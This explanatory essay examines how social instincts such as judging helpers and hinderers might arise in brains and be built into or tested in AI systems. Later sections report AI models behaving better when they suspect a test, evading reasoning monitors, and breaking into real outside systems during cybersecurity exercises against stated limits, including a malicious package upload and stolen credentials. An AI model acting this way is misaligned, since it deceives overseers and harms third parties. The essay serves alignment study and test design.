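Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot solve this problem directly. He began with an AI that should value trees. Its designers might write a goal that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world, but that model does not exist before training, and afterwards the tree concept could be anywhere in it. Turner then applied the same reasoning to the fear of death. To make people afraid of death itself, genes would have to specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. But the concept of death forms during childhood, in neurons that differ from one person to the next, so genes cannot specify which neurons the circuit should respond to.

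The same would hold for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or somebody's higher status. Turner accepts that genes can act on the senses, because the nerves from the eye always arrive in the same place. A hard-wired detector for cute faces is therefore easy to explain.

Turner argues that a built-in judgement can't depend on a concept settling in roughly the same spot in every brain. People born blind use their brains quite differently, so a circuit that checked the usual spot for thoughts about other people would check the wrong one, yet blind people care about others as much as anybody does.

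Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- Evolution overcame the obstacle, and engineers could too.
- Evolution overcame it in a way that engineers can't copy.
- Genes don't specify reactions to most abstract concepts at all.

He thought the last was by far the most likely, with genes supplying fairly simple rewards and learning rules, and most human values developing from these through experience. He at one point put the chance that genes directly target several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%. If he is right, this is fairly encouraging for engineers, because people reliably come to love their families even though no gene locates the concept of a family, so there must be indirect ways to shape what a learner values.

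### Three objections

One critic replied that a few examples can pick out a concept without defining it. Genes could in principle store ten compressed pictures of trees, and once the brain had matured, a circuit could find whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten. Genes could likewise identify death as whatever follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a creature unable to affect anything. Turner answered that these clues are themselves abstract, so genes would have as much trouble picking them out. His collaborator Quintin Pope added that children often have to learn from adults that death isn't a long sleep, and that death would stop people from getting anything else they want, which is reason enough to dislike it. The critic himself doubted that the method would still work for a very powerful AI with concepts unlike ours.

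The stored pictures are only a possible account of how brains work. The idea is much better as engineering, because programmers can keep as many examples as they like and use them to look inside a trained network.

Other critics pointed to simple cues. People may not need an inborn idea of a snake if their eyes are drawn to snake-like shapes, because a fright is then more likely to become associated with the snake than with the grass. Similarly, between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, goslings fix on a salient object and then follow it around. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a more precise one during those hours, and that the training then stops permanently.

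Turner accepts all this for anything with a characteristic look, sound or smell. But he couldn't think of any cue for things like being cheated that was reliable enough to explain how much people mind them. Hindering seems to have such a cue in some cases but not others. On the hill, one shape visibly reverses another's movement, and newborns may respond to something of the kind. Someone who hinders a colleague by not forwarding an email gives no visible cue.

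The third objection came from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist. Values are heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. If genes only set up a few rewards and people learned their values from experience, Miller would expect genetic influence to fade with age. He also thought that Turner's argument would wrongly imply that genes can't build a heart, since they have no access to the finished organ. They can build one because natural selection keeps the variants that work, and he saw no reason why a fear of death should be different.

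Byrnes answered the point about age by saying that someone whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing may never come across them in a sheltered childhood, but will have met them and found them convincing by adulthood. Inborn rewards also change with age, most obviously at puberty. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid when death seems likely, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that responds to thoughts of death and nothing else. Another participant, explaining Turner's position, said the open question was how development produces this fear, since babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of death in the abstract.

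These replies seem right about heritability. It is evidence that genes affect what people value, but it would look much the same whether genes did this through a detector for thoughts of death or through a general sensitivity to pain. Designers should take another of Miller's points more seriously.

Much of development depends on regular features of the environment as well as on genes. Lungs, for example, need air to grow properly. A drive that depends on crude cues will therefore work only if the learner grows up in the right environment, and an AI's environment is very different from a child's.

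### How a brain might do it

Byrnes accepts that the obstacle is real, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* tries to show how a brain could overcome it. He revised the account in April and May 2026, simplifying several steps of the mechanism and renaming some of its parts. The mechanism starts with crude inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. They are imprecise in the same way as the detector that makes people recoil from spiders, which also reacts to centipedes and can miss a spider that sits still. When a detector fires, it triggers a fast, involuntary shift of attention, comparable to being startled, which Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex.

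The next part is a predictor, a small circuit that learns to anticipate a hard-wired signal from whatever is active in the cortex. In the simplest textbook form of such learning, the prediction is a weighted sum of the active patterns, and after each prediction the weight of pattern *i* changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Here *y* is the actual signal, ŷ is the prediction, *x* is how active the pattern was, and η is the learning rate. Nobody has to know what any pattern stands for. If pattern 387294 tends to be active when a spider frightens someone, its weight grows, and eventually hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to cause fear.

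To get at other people's feelings, Byrnes has the brain train a predictor of this kind on its own feelings. He calls it the "interoceptive concept finder", interoception being the sense of one's own bodily state. He explains it with a smile:

1. A child's cortex sorts the child's own feelings into concepts, one of which corresponds to pleasure.
2. The child smiles when pleased, so the concepts of smiling and pleasure become linked.
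3. While the child attends to its own feelings, the predictor learns that the pleasure concept goes with the inborn pleasure signal.
4. The child sees Zoe smile. The social attention reflex briefly disconnects the feeling concepts from the child's own body, the smile activates the pleasure concept, and the predictor signals pleasure.

The Steering Subsystem now receives a pleasure signal just as the reflex fires. It can treat the pleasure as someone else's without a concept of Zoe. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, and it lasts a fraction of a second. The result can contribute to Sympathy Reward or, if Zoe is thinking about the child, to Approval Reward. The effect is stronger when an encounter feels important, which is why a boss's mood can matter more to someone than a neighbour's.

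The learning rate has to be zero in the last step. Otherwise, whenever the child saw a smile while feeling nothing in particular, the predictor's output would count as an error, and the child would gradually unlearn sympathy by looking at people. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, each such smile would weaken the link by a tenth, leaving only 12% of it after 20 smiles.

On this account, social instincts can react directly only to what others feel. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem cannot react to this, because it has no signal for saxophones. It also has no signal for hindering, so it could react to the climber's apparent frustration at the bottom of the hill, but not to a hinderer whose victim never finds out. The judgement that a designer wanted to build in would therefore occur only in response to somebody's displeasure. The reaction may also be unkind, since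 Byrnes thinks envy and schadenfreude depend on the same brief simulation.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the simulation, and much less confident about the particular circuits built on top of it. Blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which supports his view because it would be odd if these intuitions depended on inborn responses to facial expressions. Animal evidence is less decisive. Rats will free a trapped companion if they feel friendly towards it, but Byrnes says they might just find happy squeaks rewarding.

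A reader raised a harder problem, asking why the predictor doesn't make people afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes replied that it does, slightly, but that the fear fades after a few encounters with bikes where nothing bad happens. That may be good enough for a fear of spiders, but the designer of a machine that is supposed to care about people would want to know which other concepts had also come to trigger some of that care.

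### Three ingredients for a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes lists three ingredients that would be needed to build something similar into an AI that learns as a brain does.

| What the AI needs | Options | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions, with labels that code outside the learned model can use | Give the AI human-like emotions and copy the brain's method; let it watch people and then find and label its concepts; write the concepts by hand | Leans towards finding and labelling |
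| A tendency to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people | Copy the brain: detectors for people, plus some reward for attending to them | Sees no other plausible plan |
| A reward that these thoughts trigger | Copy the brain: show the AI many videos of people, and let it talk with real ones | Sees no other plausible plan |

Writing the emotion concepts by hand seems hopeless to him. Listing emotions is easy, but most of what there is to know about an emotion such as embarrassment is how it connects to faces, situations and everything else, and the AI would have to learn that anyway. Giving the AI its own emotions would follow the human example most closely. All the options would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions, which nobody has.

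Videos could support Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. So Byrnes would also have people give the AI problems and say "great!" when it solves them. A video classifier could determine whose approval counts. But people would say "great!" whenever they believed a problem was solved, so an AI could learn to convince them of this without solving it.

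### The visceral reaction updating dilemma

Finding and labelling a concept also doesn't settle what to do as the AI keeps learning. Byrnes describes a "visceral reaction updating dilemma" for any system that trains an AI's gut reactions by continually labelling things good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the system keeps correcting the AI, its labels will eventually mislead the AI, but if it stops, the AI's reactions will eventually lose their meaning.

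The predictor's learning rule shows how continued correction goes wrong. Suppose the built-in signal is a detector for smiling faces, and the AI has two relevant concepts, "this person is well" and "there is a smiling face". During training the two always occur together, so each ends up with a weight of 0.5. The AI then encounters lifelike animated faces that smile. The detector fires, but the AI predicts only 0.5 because it knows that no person is there, and this registers as an error. With a learning rate of 0.1, 20 such faces raise the weight on smiling faces to 0.94. Further experience of real people, some of them content but not smiling, pushes the weight on being well towards zero. The AI ends up responding to exactly what the detector detects. It could always tell a smiling face from a person who is well, but training has stopped that distinction from affecting what it cares about.

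If the designers had switched the correction off before the animated faces appeared, the weights would have stayed at 0.5. But the AI's concepts keep changing. It might come to think about people in terms of many finer psychological states and stop using the old concept of being well. The weight would then be attached to a pattern that is seldom active, and a person's suffering would no longer produce much of a reaction. A pattern that once stood for distress might also gradually come to stand for something else. The gosling's training stops too, which is fine for following a mother for a few months but would work poorly for an animal that kept revising its concept of a goose.

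Byrnes finds both branches of the dilemma "intuitively unacceptable", and says he used to reject one plan after another by switching between them. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that would trouble humanity's future even if nobody built such an AI. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep correcting the AI, as happens with people. He would also have the AI work on the problem of safe AI before anyone deploys radically new technology. This would postpone some of the trouble, but hard thinking about philosophy can also change an AI's concepts. He again relies on the AI's own foresight to protect the values it thinks important, which helps only if those values are good when it starts protecting them.

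### Finding social concepts in language models

Present language models are easier to work with in one respect. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a concept stays where it is while researchers look for it. They do roughly what Turner's critic imagined for trees. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher can record a model's internal activity *h* on honest and on dishonest statements and subtract the averages:

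$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{dishonest}}$$

The projection of new activity onto *v* roughly measures honesty, and adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity during a conversation steers the model. In experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers have already made models behave better or worse by adjusting a "toxic persona" feature or an honesty direction.

Simple detectors can identify deception quite accurately from a model's internal activity. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such detectors on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. When set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the detectors caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered them insufficient as a robust defence.

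Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction made them refuse without changing their assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Further training to accept harmful requests also left the representation of harm largely intact. This suggests that the connection between a concept and the reaction attached to it is more fragile than the concept itself.

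In 2026 researchers at Anthropic described similar directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario, and steering it towards calm made it less likely. Finding a direction for distress would supply something like the first of Byrnes's ingredients. It would not give the model a motivation to relieve distress, and the model presumably uses the same concept when it writes a convincing villain who torments somebody.

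Using these directions in training raises the updating dilemma again. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a detector classifies its activity as honest. The model can earn the reward by becoming honest or by changing its activity so that the detector no longer detects its lies. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in late 2024 that the second is feasible, at least for an attacker. By optimising their inputs, they could often cut the share of harmful cases that such monitors caught from 100% to 0%, while the attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. Retraining the detector along with the model keeps it current, but the model may learn to evade each new version. If the detector is frozen instead, it may stop detecting the concept accurately as the model changes.

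### Self-other overlap

Another approach does without a label for any particular emotion. In Byrnes's account of empathy, seeing someone get punched in the stomach makes us cringe because "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" activate partly the same patterns. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, among them Cameron Berg, tried to increase that overlap in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they concerned the model or somebody else, and trained the model to make its internal activity similar for both, by reducing

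$$\lVert h_{\text{self}} - h_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

Their main test, published in late 2024, involved a burglar who wants to know which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model directed him to the room with the cheap one.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.3% |
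| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The training reduced the models' general ability little or not at all. The effects are large, given that the training includes no mention of honesty. But the honest answer in the test is also the room where the model itself would go to find the expensive object. A model that partly confused "where would you send him?" with "where would you go?" would therefore look honest without having become any less willing to deceive. The test also counts misdirecting a burglar as a failure, which is odd because many people would think it the right thing to do.

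More overlap would not guarantee kindness either, if Byrnes is right that envy and schadenfreude use the same overlap as compassion. To help others, an agent also needs to distinguish itself from them to some extent. If it represented the climber's wishes as its own, it would push the climber up whenever it would like to be at the top itself.

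## How to test whether a system has the prior and acts on it

A system that seems to distinguish a helper from a hinderer may, like the model in the burglar test, be giving the right answers for the wrong reason. Saying that it has social evaluation could mean that it represents goals and harm, that it still does so in unfamiliar cases, or that this representation governs its behavior. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a system might distinguish the two pushers only on one kind of hill, or distinguish them in every setting but still push climbers down itself.

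### What a surprise score can show

Violation-of-expectation tests can reveal what a system represents even if it can't answer questions. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, as in Woodward's and Gergely's experiments, a viewer that goes by appearances should find the wrong ending surprising. Gandhi and colleagues had their networks predict each test trial step by step, and took the error on the worst-predicted step as the network's surprise:

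$$\text{surprise} = \max_t \,\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the actual video frame or action at step *t*, and *x̂* is the prediction. A network can get a pair right by a tiny margin.

The score depends partly on how the error is calculated and how the scene looks, neither of which has anything to do with agents. Scores were consistently lower when the researchers averaged the error over the whole trial. On one test of efficient movement, the network that predicted video frames got 99% of pairs right in the flat grid. A version trained and tested on 3D renderings of the same kind of scene got 66%, probably because movement in depth is harder to predict pixel by pixel. A system can therefore score poorly because it has trouble with images. It can also score well by using a shortcut, such as always expecting the direct path.

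No score counts as "infant level." Gandhi and colleagues point out that infant studies compare the average looking times of groups, so there is no measure on which infants score 100%. If infants looked at the unexpected ending two seconds longer on average, with a standard deviation of five seconds between infants, only about 66% of them would look longer at that ending. Researchers who tested 48 such infants would report a clear expectation, but with 12 they would probably report no reliable difference. Neither result would show whether a network that gets 80% of its pairs right is ahead of these infants or behind them.

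A fully trained system's score also doesn't show whether the expectation was a prior. The benchmark's networks were tested after background training, whereas infants probably need only the introductory trials. To check for a built-in prior, a tester should measure surprise before the background training and at several points during it. If the system has the prior, the expectation should appear at the start or after very few episodes.

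### Small changes to familiar stories

Testers usually ask language models questions about stories. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief problems like this, about as many as six-year-olds do. He argued that we must either accept the tests and grant that language models have theory of mind, or deny that they do and rethink the tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) restates this dilemma.

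In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the test by making the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. Models that had passed the original version still predicted that she would believe the label. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that neither conclusion in Kosinski's dilemma follows. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognising itself if it touches the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still work for animals.

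Hu and colleagues care about how a model gets its answers. People infer a mental state *M* from an action *A* by some computation *f*, and a model infers *M′* by some computation *f′*. Most tests check only whether *M* = *M′*. A lookup table for multiplication would pass such a check until somebody asked for a product missing from the table.

A model may fail an altered story even if it has the right computation. People also did worse on such variants than on the originals when other researchers tested them, although they still did significantly better than the models. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a reader has to work out that Sam can see inside, and someone who misses this may still understand beliefs. The wording can also mislead readers. If the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may take this as a hint that she is relying on the label.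 Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using control questions for these extra demands and measuring how people do instead of assuming that they are always right.

Success on an altered story can also be misleading because a company that has seen the variant can train its model on it. The model then gets that variant right but may handle all other stories exactly as before. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and suggest using open models whose weights stay fixed.

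*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) gives experimental evidence that current tests may be solvable without simulating anyone's mind. Reinforcement learning made a model with 7 billion parameters more accurate and taught it to track characters' beliefs in writing. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning grew shorter and less meaningful. Ordinary fine-tuning often matched or beat reinforcement learning without explicitly teaching any structured reasoning. A network could, however, track beliefs internally without writing about them.

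*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second generation of tests, with balanced questions that were not in the models' training data. On one of them, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored slightly above chance. Fine-tuning on similar data raised accuracy by about 27 points, but the models could have learned either to track beliefs or to recognize the patterns of this test. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the latest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably do much better, since models from 2025 already handled ordinary false-belief stories well, but a high score could be explained in the same two ways.

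A better test of unfamiliar cases might follow one person across settings. At Alon and colleagues' 2026 workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate benchmarks and argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising a person's traits across contexts. For example, a test could show a system someone blocking a colleague at work, then ask it to predict how that person would treat a rival in a game.

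### From representation to conduct

A system that predicts others perfectly may still not use those predictions. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. In simple games with very simple partners, language models could predict well but adapt poorly, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 tracked characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into suitable actions.

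How directly anyone can check the link to conduct depends on how the designer built the system.

| System | What the code or weights show | What only tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Bayesian model | The possible goals, their priors, and the probability of each explanation at every step | Whether the listed goals and the description of the scene fit reality |
| Reward function | Which events earn reward, and how much | What the trained agent has come to want |
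| Trained network | Every weight, but no labels | What a pattern of activity stands for, and whether conduct depends on it |

In Ullman and colleagues' planner, changing the weight on the climber's gain from positive to negative turns the helper into a hinderer, which shows that the variable controls the agent's behavior. This test is less complete for the newer hybrids because some of their probabilities come from a language model.

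A reward function is just as easy to read, but it shows only what the designer rewarded. If a sensor at the summit triggers the reward, an agent might learn to want climbers to reach the top, or it might only want the sensor to fire. Editing the reward afterwards wouldn't reveal which, since the agent's behaviour normally changes only after more training. To find out, a tester would have to give the agent a way to trigger the sensor without a climber.

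A trained network may have a direction that separates helping from hindering but has no effect on its behavior. Similarly, some jailbroken models represented a request as harmful and complied anyway. A tester therefore has to steer the network along the direction and see whether its behavior changes.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of conduct assume that a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This assumption fails if the system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs, testers will observe

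$$\text{misbehaviour in tests} = (1 - a)\,m$$

A model that never detects tests and misbehaves 2% of the time will score 2%. A model that detects nine tests in ten, behaves well in those, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise will also score 2%. In real use, where neither model detects a test, the second will misbehave ten times as often.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Yet the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that the similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Transformer, a news site, reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already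 concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

Models do seem to act on the suspicion that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when researchers weakened the internal features that represent test awareness in the model, misaligned behaviour rose in some cases, though the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Its good conduct was therefore only partly a response to being tested.

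Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is not enough. OpenAI warns that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside a scenario's own story, may stop appearing in a model's written reasoning as training continues. More believable scenarios help somewhat. Anthropic made its test scenarios more plausible and filtered out unrealistic moments, and both changes made ten models less likely to notice they were being tested. Testers can also replay real work. OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

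### When a model concludes that nobody is there

The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, can be worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's live database.

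Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they believed everything was simulated, but changed its view after further experiments. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

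These incidents suggest that an agent's judgement about harm doesn't affect what it does if it doesn't believe anyone is there to be harmed. This is an inference, not one of Anthropic's findings. Most people would feel free to push down a climber if they thought it was a piece of painted wood. Similarly, an agent could understand hindering very well and be strongly averse to it, and still attack a real company because it believed the company wasn't real.

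The experiments also show that disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added evidence that the system was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. When a line in the output explicitly said that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The possibility of harm seems to have affected the model's actions only once it was nearly certain that a victim existed.

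The task's momentum also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Believing it has permission can therefore disable an agent's judgement of harm, even when the agent knows the victim is real.

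Asking the model or reading its reasoning would have given testers a poor picture of all this. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which rely on a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### A test plan

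A test of all three claims could start with pairs of scenes where the same act helps in one and hinders in the other. For example, an assistant could share a list of contestants' names with a colleague who is either printing name badges or trying to judge the entries without knowing who made them.

| What the assistant does | Colleague printing badges | Colleague judging blind |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the names | Helps | Hinders |
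| Withholds the names | Hinders | Helps |

A system that treats sharing as kind and withholding as unkind gets exactly half of these right. The testers could build the same pattern from moving shapes. For example, closing a door hinders a shape trying to get through it but helps one hiding from a pursuer. The testers should write new scenes, keep them private, and freeze the system before using them. Some scenes should state what the colleague wants, and others should require inferring it from what the colleague does. The testers should also have people judge the same scenes, and ask both the people and the system simple control questions to check that they have understood the physical facts.

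The next step is to look for the supposed concept inside the system. The testers would use half of the scenes to find a direction in the network's activity that separates helping from hindering, regardless of the specific act. They would then weaken that direction while the system judges the other half. For comparison, they should weaken random directions by the same amount, and also a direction for unpleasant language in general. If only the first intervention impairs the judgements, and the system can still answer the control questions, the direction probably represents the concept.

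To measure conduct, the testers need a situation in which hindering someone would be useful to the system. Suppose an agent has a job to finish on a shared computer and needs more disk space, which it can get by deleting another user's files. In one version the owner still needs the files, and in the other the owner has asked for their deletion. The measure is the difference

$$E = P(\text{delete} \mid \text{unwanted}) - P(\text{delete} \mid \text{needed})$$

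Suppose the agent deletes unwanted files 90% of the time and needed ones 10% of the time, so *E* is 0.8. If weakening the concept raises the rate for needed files to 60% and leaves the other rate unchanged, *E* falls to 0.3, and the agent's restraint depended largely on the concept. With 100 runs for each rate, the margin of error on that fall of 0.5 is about 0.14. If *E* stays at 0.8 even though the agent can no longer judge the scenes correctly, something else is restraining it, perhaps a learned rule about deleting files. If *E* was near zero from the start in an agent that judged the scenes correctly, the agent had the concept of hindering but did not act on it.

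The testers should also vary whether the agent has reason to think the other user exists. Some runs could be openly fictional, some realistic, and some could involve real people who have agreed to take part and whose files are backed up. In further runs, the testers could weaken any internal signs of test awareness to see how much of *E* depends on them. Deleting files in an openly fictional run hurts nobody, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign. It is more worrying if the agent decides that real users are fictional. To check for this, the testers can show fresh copies of the agent the same evidence outside the task, as Anthropic did, and see whether the agent stops recognising people as real when they are an obstacle to its task.
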